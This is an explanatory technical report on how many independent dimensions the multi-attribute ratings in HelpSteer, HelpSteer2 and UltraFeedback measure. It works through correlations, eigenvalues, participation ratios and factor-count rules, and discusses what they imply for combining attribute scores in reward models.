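# Factor structure of multi-attribute ratings of AI assistant responses

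## What do multi-attribute datasets record, and why ask how many dimensions they have?

Developers of AI assistants collect ratings of their models' responses and use them to train better models. In a multi-attribute dataset, each response has separate scores for several qualities, or attributes, such as helpfulness, correctness, honesty or verbosity. Human raters scored the responses in HelpSteer (2023) and HelpSteer2 (2024), both from NVIDIA, while OpenAI's GPT-4 scored those in UltraFeedback (2023), from researchers at Tsinghua University and partner companies. Factor analysis and related statistical methods can estimate how many separate things the scores measure, which may be fewer than the number of attributes.

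The HelpSteer instructions to annotators include a small worked case. The user supplies a paragraph about blue light and wants it summarized in two sentences. The paragraph explains that blue light has a short wavelength, that doctors associate short wavelengths with eye damage, and that computer screens and televisions emit more of it than most electronics do. One response copies the paragraph's opening sentence and stops there. Two others give proper summaries. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HELPSTEER*, printed these model ratings, each on a scale from 0 to 4:

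| Response | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied opening sentence | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Proper summary, more technical wording | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Proper summary, plainer wording | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The five numbers in a row could be five pieces of information or one piece repeated. Helpfulness and correctness drop together for the copied sentence, while coherence stays at 4. The sentence matches the source text word for word, so it isn't false. It presumably gets 1 for correctness because HelpSteer's definition of correctness also covers completeness, and the response leaves out most of the paragraph, which also makes it useless. Three examples can't settle anything about a dataset of 37,120 responses, but they show how one fault can lower two ratings.

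### How the ratings came about

For HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues gathered 10,459 single-turn prompts. The annotation company Scale AI wrote about half of them, and the rest came from templates. Many include a text that the assistant has to summarize, rewrite or extract facts from. A single in-house model with 43 billion parameters answered each prompt four times. About 200 annotators in the United States rated the responses after a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. They scored each response without comparing it to the other answers to the same prompt. Reviewers checked the scores afterwards, but only one annotator rated each response, so readers can't tell from the published scores whether a rating reflects a property of the response or a habit of the annotator.

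*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) changed most of this. It took over 95% of its prompts from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users post their conversations, and collected two responses to each prompt, each from a different source. Three generations of NVIDIA's own models wrote about 86% of the responses, the open model Mixtral-8x7B wrote 7.9%, and people wrote 5.9%. At least three annotators, from a pool of about 1,000, rated every response on the same five attributes and the same scale from 0 to 4. They rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other, which was meant to calibrate the scores so that a much better response would get a much higher helpfulness score.

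The team then filtered the data, removing about half of all annotations and leaving 21,362 responses to 10,681 prompts. When annotators differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness, two more people rated the response, and the team kept the three annotations that agreed best. It dropped annotators who consistently disagreed with others, as well as prompts where the helpfulness ratings of either response still differed by more than 2 points. Because both 2-point rules use only helpfulness ratings, the dataset favors responses whose overall quality people agree on. This is sensible for training, but it means the dataset is not a neutral sample for studying how the attributes relate to each other.

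UltraFeedback is much larger, and no human rated its responses. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, drew 63,967 instructions from six public datasets and had four models, picked at random from a pool of 17, answer each one, which gave 255,864 responses. To make the responses more varied, they also gave each model a randomly chosen principle to follow, such as admitting uncertainty or sticking to known facts. The pool ranges from GPT-4 to small, weak models. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *UltraFeedback* entry, part of a database of model evaluations, the mean rating per model runs from 4.50 for GPT-4 to 2.60 for Falcon-40B and Pythia-12B.

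GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It scored all four responses to an instruction together, one attribute at a time, because Cui and colleagues worried that its scoring would vary between separate runs. In a separate step, GPT-4 wrote a critique of each response and gave it an overall score out of 10. GPT-4 was also one of the 17 models in the pool, so it graded some of its own responses.

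### Where the definitions already overlap

The annotators for both HelpSteer datasets worked from nearly the same definitions:

- **Helpfulness**: how useful the response is overall. The HelpSteer2 guidelines gloss it as an "overall quality rating".
- **Correctness**: the response sticks to facts, with no mistakes or invented content, and covers everything the instruction requires.
- **Coherence**: the response is clear, consistent in content and style, and free of repetition.
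- **Complexity**: how difficult the language is, from words a child understands to the professional language of a lawyer or scientist.
- **Verbosity**: how wordy the response is, given what the prompt calls for. A bare "yes" to a yes-or-no question is succinct.

Helpfulness is closer to an overall score than to a fifth attribute. When Wang and colleagues designed HelpSteer, they intended the other four attributes to be the basis for assessing helpfulness. The descriptions of the rating levels for helpfulness and correctness also overlap. A response scores 0 on correctness if it is irrelevant to the prompt, and 0 on helpfulness if it misses the essence of what the user wanted. It is hard to think of a response that fits only one of these descriptions.

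Coherence and verbosity also overlap somewhat. Repetition counts against coherence, and the guidelines list it as one of the things that can make a response verbose, so a repetitive response should score lower on coherence and higher on verbosity. Complexity and verbosity scores describe a response without grading it, so a 4 is better than a 0 only if the user wanted something long or technical.

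The definitions allow a response to score differently on helpfulness and correctness. In one example from the HelpSteer2 guidelines, the user wants a yes or no answer on whether a paragraph about a pop song contains religious comments. The answer "No" gets 4 for both helpfulness and correctness. A correct answer in a full sentence also gets 4 for correctness but only 3 for helpfulness, with a verbosity of 2 instead of 0. HelpSteer2 annotators also marked each response as safe or unsafe, but that mark is not one of the dataset's five attributes.

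UltraFeedback's four attributes look more distinct at first. Cui and colleagues describe them briefly:

- **Instruction-following**: the response does what the user intended and respects any extra restrictions.
- **Helpfulness**: it gives useful and correct answers.
- **Truthfulness**: it stays grounded in the instruction and in real-world knowledge, without fabrication or self-contradiction.
- **Honesty**: the model knows what it does and doesn't know, and expresses uncertainty when it is unsure.

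The definition of helpfulness already includes the word "correct", and the attributes overlap much more in the detailed scoring levels. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, reprints an adapted version of these levels. Argilla's *ultrafeedback*, a software component built on the same prompt template, has almost identical wording. The honesty guideline treats a response that expresses no doubt as confident. The table below condenses the levels for helpfulness and truthfulness, and gives the honesty levels for confident responses.

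| Score | Helpfulness | Honesty, if the response expresses no doubt | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Significant inaccuracies or fabrication | Entirely wrong | Entirely unreliable |
| 2 | Errors that may cause confusion | Major errors | Nearly half hallucinated |
| 3 | Accurate and useful | Minor errors | Truthful overall, partial misunderstanding |
| 4 | Accurate and extensive | (does not apply) | Slight hallucination |
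| 5 | Accurate and in-depth | Correct | No hallucination |

When an answer doesn't hedge, its honesty score depends only on its accuracy. The bottom two levels of helpfulness also depend only on accuracy, so a response with serious errors stays there however much information it contains. A rater who followed these instructions exactly would have to give a confident, thoroughly wrong answer the lowest score for honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. The honesty and truthfulness scores can differ only when the response hedges or declines to answer. For example, "I don't know" gets 3 for honesty, but it contains no false statements that would lower its truthfulness score.

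Instruction-following is the attribute most distinct from accuracy. A biography full of invented facts, written in exactly the three paragraphs the user wanted, could plausibly get 5 for instruction-following and 1 for everything else. The two attributes still overlap, because the truthfulness guideline lists content that departs from the instruction as a type of hallucination.

### From overlapping words to overlapping numbers

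The points above concern only wording. Finding out whether the ratings overlap, and by how much, requires data. The basic tool is the correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two attributes move together across many responses. It is near 1 if responses that score high on one attribute almost always score high on the other, near 0 if the two scores have little or no straight-line relationship, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises.

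When several attributes all correlate with each other, they may share a common cause. A factor is an unobserved variable that an analyst assumes to cause the shared variation. For example, people's height, arm length and shoe size correlate, and a single factor called body size could explain most of that. For assistant responses, the candidate is an overall quality factor that would influence helpfulness, correctness and similar attributes. The number of dimensions in a dataset is the number of factors needed to reproduce the pattern in the ratings. A dataset with five attributes could need anywhere from one to five factors.

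Factor analysis can identify a factor without showing what caused it. Overlapping attribute definitions could produce one. So could the responses themselves, since a weak model may well get the facts wrong, ignore the instruction and ramble in the same answer. Raters could also produce a factor through the halo effect, where their general impression of a response influences every separate score.

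### Why the count matters

These ratings are mainly used to train reward models. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and predicts how good raters would find the response. Developers then train an assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Wang and colleagues built a reward model on HelpSteer2 that outputs five numbers, one for each attribute. But training an assistant usually requires ranking its responses, so developers need to combine these numbers into a composite score, which is a sum of several attribute ratings, usually weighted.

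The HelpSteer2 reward model based on Llama 3 70B used weights of 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness, 0.45 for coherence, 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity. The team chose them by searching for the best performance on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses. The weights were meant for the model's predictions, not for human scores, so applying them to the blue-light ratings is only an illustration. The plainer of the two proper summaries gets 7.9 and the copied sentence gets 2.75. Of the 5.15-point gap, 2.6 comes from helpfulness and 2.4 from correctness. If both ratings dropped because the copied sentence left out most of the paragraph, the composite penalizes that omission twice.

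UltraFeedback's usual composite is simpler. Cui and colleagues averaged the four attributes to get the training signal for their main reward model, UltraRM. Equal weights on the attributes can still favor one quality over another, as two sets of invented scores that fit the written levels illustrate. A response that follows its instruction perfectly but is confidently wrong on major points might score 5, 2, 2 and 2, for an average of 2.75. A response that is accurate throughout but ignores one of the user's restrictions might score 3, 5, 5 and 5, for an average of 4.5. Accuracy affects three of the four scores and obedience to the instruction affects one, so the average counts accuracy three times. Nobody decided on that weighting, and although it may be reasonable, it should be chosen deliberately.

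Researchers still build composites this way. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a new dataset modeled on UltraFeedback, with GPT-5-mini as the judge and a plain average of the four attributes as the final score. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, criticizes the "simplistic use of mean scores in HelpSteer" and finds that the resulting rankings often disagree with a specialized reward model. Other projects reduce the ratings to pairs, which also requires a single ranking. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026) uses the highest-rated of UltraFeedback's four responses to each prompt as the chosen answer and the lowest-rated as the rejected one, and does the same with HelpSteer2's two responses.

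If the attributes are one quality under several names, such a reduction loses little, and the extra columns mostly add to the cost of collecting the data. If they are distinct, the reduction hides choices between them. *Helpful or Safe?*, a paper on the widely used chosen-or-rejected version of UltraFeedback, points out that when the helpful answer and the safe answer differ, the label can favor only one. Cui and colleagues did not deliberately include safety conversations, and none of their four attributes is a safety rating. If a developer adds a safety rating to the average, its nominal weight is one fifth, but its effective weight, the share of the composite's variance that it contributes, also depends on how strongly the other four attributes correlate with one another.

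## How is the number of dimensions in a set of ratings estimated?

The calculation starts from a table with one row for each response and one column for each attribute, which for HelpSteer2 is 21,362 rows and five columns. An analyst usually standardizes each column by subtracting the attribute's mean from every score and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every attribute has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The correlation between two attributes is then the average product of their standardized scores across all responses. The correlation matrix lists the correlation for every pair of attributes. Five attributes form ten pairs, and four form six.

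Without standardizing, attributes with widely spread scores would count for more. If raters gave almost every response a 4 for coherence, an analysis of the raw scores would nearly ignore coherence. Rating scales from 0 to 4 are arbitrary, and Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, considers standardizing perhaps the only reasonable option for arbitrary scales. Standardizing also helps when comparing sources whose scores differ in spread. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) uses correlations to compare people's answers on 15 survey outcomes with answers from two AI models, because the total spread differed between the people and the models.

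### From correlations to eigenvalues

Principal component analysis replaces the attributes with an equal number of principal components. The first component is the weighted sum of the standardized attributes that varies most across responses, on the condition that the squared weights add up to 1. (Without that condition, scaling up the weights would always increase the variance.) Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most under the same condition while being uncorrelated with all earlier components. The variance of each component is its eigenvalue. In matrix notation, the weights v and the eigenvalue λ satisfy Rv = λv, where R is the correlation matrix. Each standardized attribute contributes a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues of k attributes add up to k.

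For two attributes with a positive correlation r, one component is their sum divided by √2, with an eigenvalue of 1 + r. The other is their difference divided by √2, with an eigenvalue of 1 − r. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.943, so the eigenvalues are 1.943 and 0.057. The sum accounts for 97% of the variance, and the remaining 3% comes from differences between a response's helpfulness and correctness ratings.

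If every pair of k attributes has the same positive correlation r, the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is 1 + (k − 1)r and the others are all 1 − r. Four attributes with r = 0.8 therefore have eigenvalues of 3.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the first component accounts for 85% of the variance.

### The participation ratio

The participation ratio turns the list of eigenvalues into a single number:

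participation ratio = (sum of the eigenvalues)² / (sum of the squared eigenvalues)

The participation ratio equals k, the number of attributes, when all the eigenvalues are the same, and 1 when one component holds all the variance. For two attributes correlated at r = 0.943, it is 2² / (1.943² + 0.057²), or about 1.06. For four attributes with every pair correlated at r = 0.8, it is 4² / (3.4² + 3 × 0.2²) = 16 / 11.68, or about 1.37. By this measure, the four columns of ratings count as about 1.37 uncorrelated columns of equal variance.

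There is a shortcut that avoids the eigenvalues. Their squares add up to the same total as the squares of all the entries in the correlation matrix. If every correlation is r, the matrix has k ones on its diagonal and k(k − 1) entries of r elsewhere, so the total is k + k(k − 1)r². Dividing k² by this total gives

participation ratio = k / (1 + (k − 1)r²)

When the correlations differ, the average of the squared correlations replaces r². *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* gives a more general version for covariances between neurons. The shortcut is useful because it requires only the correlation table, which papers often print without eigenvalues.

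Because the formula squares each correlation, a correlation of −0.5 lowers the ratio exactly as much as one of 0.5. When attributes correlate strongly, adding more raises the ratio very little. If every pair correlates at 0.8, a fifth attribute raises the ratio from 1.37 to 1.40, and no number of further attributes could raise it above 1.56. The ratio also depends on the pattern of correlations, not just their average. If four attributes all correlate at 0.3, the ratio is 3.15. If they instead form two pairs, with a correlation of 0.9 within each pair and none between pairs, the average correlation is still 0.3 but the ratio is 2.21.

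The main alternative to the participation ratio is an entropy index. It divides each eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues, treats the results as probabilities, and takes the exponential of their Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread. The entropy index is usually higher than the participation ratio, and *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) explains why it can never be lower. For the two examples above, it is 1.14 and 1.80, compared with participation ratios of 1.06 and 1.37. Del Giudice recommends the entropy index for general use and the participation ratio as a more conservative estimate or a reasonable lower bound. A participation ratio of 1.37 does not show that the ratings have one dimension plus a bit of noise, because this measure gives small eigenvalues little weight whether or not they come from noise.

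### Components are not factors

A principal component is just a weighted sum of the observed ratings, and together the components account for all of their variance, including rating errors and anything peculiar to a single attribute. Factor analysis instead assumes a model of where the ratings come from. With one factor, the model for each attribute is

standardized score = loading × factor + unique part

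The unique parts are uncorrelated with the factor and with each other, so the factor accounts for all the correlations between attributes. The correlation between any two attributes should equal the product of their loadings. An attribute's squared loading is its communality, the share of its variance that the factor explains, and the remaining share is its uniqueness. With several uncorrelated factors, the communality is the sum of the attribute's squared loadings.

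If four attributes all correlate with each other at 0.8, a one-factor model fits them perfectly, with loadings of √0.8, or 0.89, and communalities of 0.8. The factor explains 80% of the variance, slightly less than the first principal component's 85%, because the component also includes some of the unique variance. The gap is wider when the correlations are weaker. At r = 0.3, the first component explains 47.5% of the variance and the factor only 30%. One factor still reproduces every correlation exactly, even though the participation ratio is 3.15.

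The same ratings can have one factor and about three effective dimensions. The factor count covers only what the attributes share, while effective dimensionality also includes what they don't share, even pure error. Gutiérrez, Aluja and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the difference with simulated questionnaires in *Quantifying spectral information and redundancy in high-dimensional personality taxonomies*. They generated data from three uncorrelated factors with six questions each. Parallel analysis, a method for counting factors, recovered the three factors, but the entropy index of effective dimensionality averaged 6.14 when reliability was 0.80. Lowering reliability to 0.60 raised the index by 57%. Noise also makes ratings look higher-dimensional, unless the analyst first corrects the correlations for unreliability.

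### Loadings and rotation

With two or more factors, the loadings are no longer unique. Mueller (2023), in *Exploratory Factor Analysis*, analyzes six tests of mental ability: general ability, picture completion, block design, mazes, reading and vocabulary. The first principal component gives every test a weight of the same sign, so it resembles overall ability. The second contrasts the two verbal tests with the three visual ones. In a two-factor model of the same data, however, reading (0.96) and vocabulary (0.79) load mainly on one factor, and block design (0.86) and picture completion (0.62) mainly on the other. The two factors together explain about 95% of the variance in reading scores but only about 23% of the variance in mazes scores (their communalities).

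Rotation accounts for part of the difference. Each attribute can be pictured as a point on a graph whose axes are the factors. Turning the axes changes the loadings but doesn't move the points, so the communalities and the fit to the correlations stay the same. Analysts choose the position of the axes that is easiest to interpret. Varimax, a common choice, keeps the factors uncorrelated and tries to give each attribute a high loading on one factor and low loadings on the rest. Oblique methods allow the factors to correlate.

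The choice of rotation matters when looking for an overall quality factor. Before rotation, a general factor often appears as the first factor, with all the attributes loading on it. Varimax tends to spread its variance across several factors, which then look separate because the method forces them to be uncorrelated. An oblique rotation would show the overlap as a correlation between factors. By the formula above, two factors that correlate at 0.7 have a participation ratio of 1.34, so counting them as two dimensions overstates how distinct they are. Gutiérrez and colleagues made a similar calculation with the entropy index for five personality questionnaires. With the most strongly oblique methods, the effective number of factors averaged 75% of the nominal number.

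### Rules for how many factors to keep

Principal component analysis returns as many components as there are attributes, even if the ratings are random numbers. Analysts need some way to decide which ones are worth keeping, and three rules are common:

- **Eigenvalue above one** (the Kaiser criterion). Uncorrelated attributes would all have eigenvalues of 1, so a component worth keeping should hold more variance than a single attribute.
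- **Scree plot**. The analyst plots the eigenvalues from largest to smallest, looks for the "elbow" where the curve flattens, and keeps those before it.
- **Parallel analysis**. The analyst generates many random datasets of the same size as the real one, with no correlations built in, and calculates their eigenvalues. A real component stays if its eigenvalue exceeds the one in the same position in, usually, 95% of the random datasets. *Beyond Unidimensionality* (2026), for example, uses 500 random datasets to analyze performance ratings.

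The eigenvalue-above-one rule doesn't account for chance correlations. In a finite sample, even unrelated attributes correlate slightly, which pushes about half of the eigenvalues above 1. In *An Empirical Kaiser Criterion*, Braeken and van Assen (2017) simulated data with no factors. With eight or more variables, the rule produced more than two factors every time. Parallel analysis correctly produced none in about 95% of cases, as expected from its 95% cutoff.

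The rules can disagree badly on real data. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) analyzes people's agreement with 103 statements about whether an AI system shares their values. *Factor Analysis* (2021), a set of lecture slides, uses a 60-item personality questionnaire meant to measure six traits. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) looks for a general ability behind AI models' scores on six benchmarks, and *Teaching Software Metrology* (2024) uses a very large software engineering dataset.

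| Analysis | Eigenvalue above one | Parallel analysis | Scree plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegemann and colleagues | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| *Factor Analysis* | about 16 | 9 | about 9 |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 2 | 1 | not stated |
| *Teaching Software Metrology* | 5 | 21 | not stated |

In the benchmark data, the second eigenvalue was 1.49, but with so few AI models in the sample, random data could reach 1.92. Many of the statements Hegemann and colleagues used had similar meanings, and small groups of near-duplicates can form minor factors that are too strong to be chance but not very interesting. The eigenvalues fell from 7.58 for the second factor to 2.57 for the third before leveling off, and the team kept two factors. This was a judgment about which factors matter, and someone else could reasonably have kept three.

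The count of 21 probably reflects a second version of parallel analysis, which replaces the ones on the diagonal of the correlation matrix with estimated communalities so that only shared variance counts. Random data then have eigenvalues near 0 instead of near 1, and in a very large sample even a trivial factor has an eigenvalue above that. *Teaching Software Metrology* warns that parallel analysis overestimates the number of factors in datasets of this size. In *Multidimensionality of hallucination-like experiences*, the shared-variance version also supported more factors than the component version, which supported three.

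In HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback, the component version of parallel analysis nearly always gives the same count as the eigenvalue-above-one rule, because the largest eigenvalue of random data is barely above 1 in samples this large. Braeken and van Assen approximate its upper limit as (1 + √(variables / sample size))². This limit is 1.03 for HelpSteer2, with five attributes and 21,362 responses, and below 1.01 for UltraFeedback, with four attributes and 255,864 responses.

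Both rules can still miss a real factor. Because the eigenvalues must add up to k, a large first eigenvalue forces the rest to be small. In one of Braeken and van Assen's examples, four factors have five variables each and correlate at 0.6. Parallel analysis on a sample of 200 found only one factor. Their method, the empirical Kaiser criterion, found all four because it lowers the threshold for later eigenvalues according to how much variance the earlier ones account for.

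Multi-attribute ratings have even fewer variables per factor. In an invented example, helpfulness and correctness depend on one factor, complexity and verbosity depend on another, every communality is 0.8, and the two factors correlate at 0.7. Braeken and van Assen's formula gives population eigenvalues of 2.92, 0.68, 0.2 and 0.2. Because the second eigenvalue is well below 1, the eigenvalue-above-one rule and the component version of parallel analysis would both give one factor instead of two, and collecting more responses would not help. The empirical Kaiser criterion would also give one factor, because its threshold is never below 1. With two attributes per factor, the second eigenvalue exceeds 1 only if the factors correlate below 0.5, however high the loadings are.

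### The limit set by few attributes

Factor analysis can test the two-factor model directly by checking whether it reproduces the correlations better than a one-factor model does, but four attributes don't provide enough information for this test.

A covariance matrix for p attributes contains p(p + 1)/2 distinct numbers. A model with m factors has pm loadings and p unique variances to estimate. Rotation makes m(m − 1)/2 of these redundant, which leaves pm + p − m(m − 1)/2 free parameters, the count used in *On the identifiability of Bayesian factor analytic models* (2020). Subtracting the free parameters from the distinct numbers gives the degrees of freedom:

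degrees of freedom = ((p − m)² − (p + m)) / 2

A factor model is testable only if its degrees of freedom are positive. At zero, the model has as many parameters as there are correlations to explain, so a good fit is no evidence for it. Below zero, many different sets of parameters can fit the same correlations.

| Attributes | One factor | Two factors | Three factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | below zero | below zero |
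| 4 | 2 | −1 | below zero |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | −2 |
| 6 | 9 | 4 | 0 |

The last row matches Mueller's six ability tests. A one-factor model failed the chi-square test of fit (75.18 on 9 degrees of freedom), and a two-factor model passed (6.11 on 4 degrees of freedom, p = 0.19). A three-factor model has zero degrees of freedom, so its fit could not be tested.

With UltraFeedback's four attributes, exploratory factor analysis can therefore test only a one-factor model. If that model fits, the data are consistent with a single shared dimension. If it doesn't, one factor is not enough, but the analysis cannot establish what should replace it. With HelpSteer's five attributes, it can test at most two factors, which leaves one degree of freedom. *When it counts* (2023) derives a stricter limit for identifying the factors, (p − 1)/2, which also allows one factor for four attributes and two for five.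 HelpSteer's limit may be lower, however, because attributes that load on no factor don't count toward p in this formula. If verbosity had nothing in common with the other four attributes, only one factor would be testable.

The chi-square statistic grows with the number of responses, so with tens of thousands of ratings the test will reject a one-factor model over discrepancies too small to matter in practice. The size of the differences between the model's predicted correlations and the observed ones is a more useful measure of fit.

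These limits don't apply to the participation ratio, which needs no model and works for any number of attributes. But because it uses no model, it can't show whether a small eigenvalue comes from a real second factor or from noise.

### Pearson or polychoric correlations

The usual (Pearson) correlation treats the steps of a rating scale as equal, so going from 1 to 2 counts as the same improvement as going from 3 to 4. Raters may not use the scale that way. On a five-point scale, raters must also give the same score to some responses they could tell apart, which usually weakens correlations, especially when most scores are near one end of the scale.

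A polychoric correlation is meant to undo this. It assumes that each rating reflects a continuous, normally distributed judgment, which the rater divides into five categories at certain thresholds. The method estimates the thresholds and the correlation between the two underlying judgments from how often each pair of scores occurs together. Polychoric correlations are usually further from zero than Pearson correlations, and therefore give fewer effective dimensions. When Gutiérrez and colleagues recalculated their questionnaire results this way, using the equivalent method for yes-or-no items, effective dimensionality fell by an average of 26.5%, with a range of 16% to 39% across questionnaires. The order of the questionnaires stayed the same, which suggests that comparisons between datasets are more reliable than the individual estimates.

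Polychoric correlations are not always more accurate. They assume a normal distribution, which is doubtful if, for example, most responses are fine and a minority fail completely. The method also estimates the correlation for each pair of attributes separately, so the correlations may be inconsistent with each other. Del Giudice notes that some eigenvalues can then be negative, which is impossible for a variance, and that the usual fix is to substitute the nearest valid matrix. For rating datasets, it would be best to report both Pearson and polychoric correlations. Reward models train on the scores as recorded, so Pearson correlations describe the data they are trained on, while polychoric correlations are a better guide to the judgments behind the scores if the normality assumption holds.

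### Which responses to compare

What counts as a row in the table can matter even more. Pooling all responses mixes several kinds of variation: some prompts are harder and lower every score, some models are better at everything, and responses to the same prompt differ from each other. An analyst can separate these by averaging the scores for each prompt or model, or by subtracting the prompt's average from each response's scores before calculating the correlations. With two responses per prompt, as in HelpSteer2, the subtraction amounts to correlating the differences between the two responses' scores.

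The estimated number of dimensions can differ depending on whether it is calculated from prompt averages, differences within prompts, or the pooled ratings. In an invented example, two attributes each have half of their variance between prompts and half within prompts. Their prompt averages correlate at 0.9, but their differences within a prompt correlate at only 0.3, so the pooled correlation is 0.6. The participation ratio is 1.10 for the prompt averages, 1.83 within prompts and 1.47 for the pooled data, and all three correctly describe the same ratings. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which studies how varied language models' outputs are, calculates the ratio within groups, between groups and for the pooled data, and notes that the pooled value is generally not the sum of the other two.

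Removing a source of variation can also change the factor count. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applied parallel analysis to AI models' benchmark scores and found five factors. Adjusting the scores for model size lowered the largest eigenvalue from 11.70 to 9.34, and a sixth factor narrowly passed the parallel analysis, but the study still used five.

For reward models, the within-prompt correlations matter most, because these models compare answers to the same question. Pooled correlations could make two attributes look interchangeable even if they often rank those answers differently. Correlations between model averages are more useful for other purposes, such as checking whether a leaderboard needs separate columns for honesty and helpfulness. Averaging over thousands of responses removes most of the random rating error, which tends to strengthen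 the correlations, but it leaves very few rows. UltraFeedback has 17 models, and with four attributes the formula for random data puts the upper limit of the largest eigenvalue at about 2.2, so a second factor would have almost no chance of showing up.

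## How many dimensions do human ratings of assistant responses show?

The only correlations published for HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 are those between helpfulness and each of the other four attributes, which make up four of the ten pairs. These four show that helpfulness and correctness are nearly the same dimension and that complexity and verbosity mostly lie outside it. The total number of dimensions is less certain, because the participation ratio ranges from 2.4 to 3.2, out of a possible 5, across plausible values for the six missing correlations.

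### Correlations with helpfulness

Wang and colleagues reported the correlations and standard deviations for both datasets. The last two columns give slopes calculated from these figures. A slope is the average difference in helpfulness that goes with a one-point difference in the attribute. It equals the correlation times the standard deviation of helpfulness (0.98 in HelpSteer, 1.27 in HelpSteer2), divided by the standard deviation of the attribute.

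| Attribute | Correlation, HelpSteer | Correlation, HelpSteer2 | Std. dev., HelpSteer | Std. dev., HelpSteer2 | Slope, HelpSteer | Slope, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.8525 | 0.9430 | 0.99 | 1.27 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.6348 | 0.4979 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Complexity | 0.2361 | 0.1805 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Verbosity | 0.2555 | 0.0600 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

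Coherence has a much weaker correlation with helpfulness in HelpSteer2 than in HelpSteer, but a steeper slope. Average coherence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 4, so most responses are now near the top of the scale. Wang and colleagues give this as the likely reason for the weaker correlation, and the slopes support their explanation. Incoherent responses became rarer, but responses rated one point lower on coherence were still rated about one point lower on helpfulness, on average.

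They also conclude that complexity and verbosity influenced HelpSteer2's annotators less. This is true of verbosity, whose slope fell by more than half, but not of complexity, whose correlation with helpfulness fell only because complexity scores varied less and helpfulness scores varied more.

Response length may explain the change in verbosity. The average response grew from 497 characters in HelpSteer to 1,493 in HelpSteer2, and average verbosity rose from 1.53 to 2.00. Many HelpSteer responses were terse, so extra text probably often added something missing. HelpSteer2 may have a wider mix of responses that are too short and responses that are padded. Helpfulness would then rise with verbosity up to a point and fall after it, so the two could be related despite a correlation of only 0.06. Plotting average helpfulness at each level of verbosity would show whether this pattern exists.

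Wang and colleagues suggest that the correlation rose for correctness because factual accuracy matters more once nearly all responses are coherent. But the wider spread of correctness scores in HelpSteer2 explains much of the increase, since a wider spread raises a correlation even if nothing else changes. Combining HelpSteer's slope and scatter with HelpSteer2's spread gives a correlation of 0.90. The rest of the increase could come from HelpSteer2's extra annotators and its filtering by agreement on helpfulness.

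All of these correlations pool responses to different prompts. Some evidence compares responses to the same prompt, but only on overall quality. After scoring both responses to a prompt, HelpSteer2's annotators also stated which one they preferred and how strongly, from "slightly better" to "much better". *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.90 between this preference and the difference in helpfulness scores, so the preference is mostly another measurement of the same dimension. It does make finer distinctions, since annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the cases where both had the same helpfulness score.

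### Four attributes explain little more than one

Wang and colleagues used regression to predict helpfulness in HelpSteer from the other four attributes. Together, the four explain 73.0% of the variance, and each is a statistically significant predictor. They call this a "comprehensive understanding of the factors driving helpfulness".

Correctness alone explains 72.7% of the variance (its squared correlation, 0.8525²), which is nearly all of that 73.0%. Coherence, complexity and verbosity together add about 0.3 percentage points. With 37,120 responses, even a partial correlation of about 0.01 is statistically significant, so significance is little evidence that a predictor has a sizable effect.

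Coherence isn't useless as a predictor. On its own it would explain 40% of the variance. It adds almost nothing to correctness because the two overlap so much, and this makes it possible to estimate a correlation that the paper doesn't print. If r is the correlation between correctness and coherence, adding coherence to a regression that already includes correctness raises the explained share by

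(0.6348 − 0.8525r)² / (1 − r²)

This can't exceed the amount that all three attributes add together. Allowing for rounding in the 73.0%, r must lie between about 0.69 and 0.79. By the same calculation, the correlation of correctness with complexity is between 0.21 and 0.34, and with verbosity between 0.23 and 0.37.

These values imply that correctness is closer to being the overall quality factor than helpfulness is, even though helpfulness was meant to be the overall score. Among HelpSteer responses with the same correctness score, the more coherent ones were rated hardly more helpful (the partial correlation is at most 0.12). In a one-factor model of helpfulness, correctness and coherence, correctness would have a loading close to 1. Correctness probably has this role because it also covers completeness, and a response that is accurate and complete is usually helpful.

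The other 27% of the variance in helpfulness comes from rating error and from anything that makes a response more useful without making it more correct. The two can't be separated in HelpSteer because only one annotator rated each response. In HelpSteer2, correctness alone explains 88.9% of the variance, which leaves at most 11.1% for the other three attributes and rating error combined.

### Are length and depth a second dimension?

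The table of correlations suggests two clusters, one for overall quality (helpfulness, correctness and coherence) and one for length and depth (verbosity and complexity). But two attributes can both be unrelated to helpfulness without being related to each other, so the two-cluster reading depends on the correlation between verbosity and complexity. A literature search found no published value for that correlation, and no full five-by-five matrix, principal component analysis or factor analysis of either dataset. NVIDIA has released the ratings, so anyone could calculate all of these in a few minutes.

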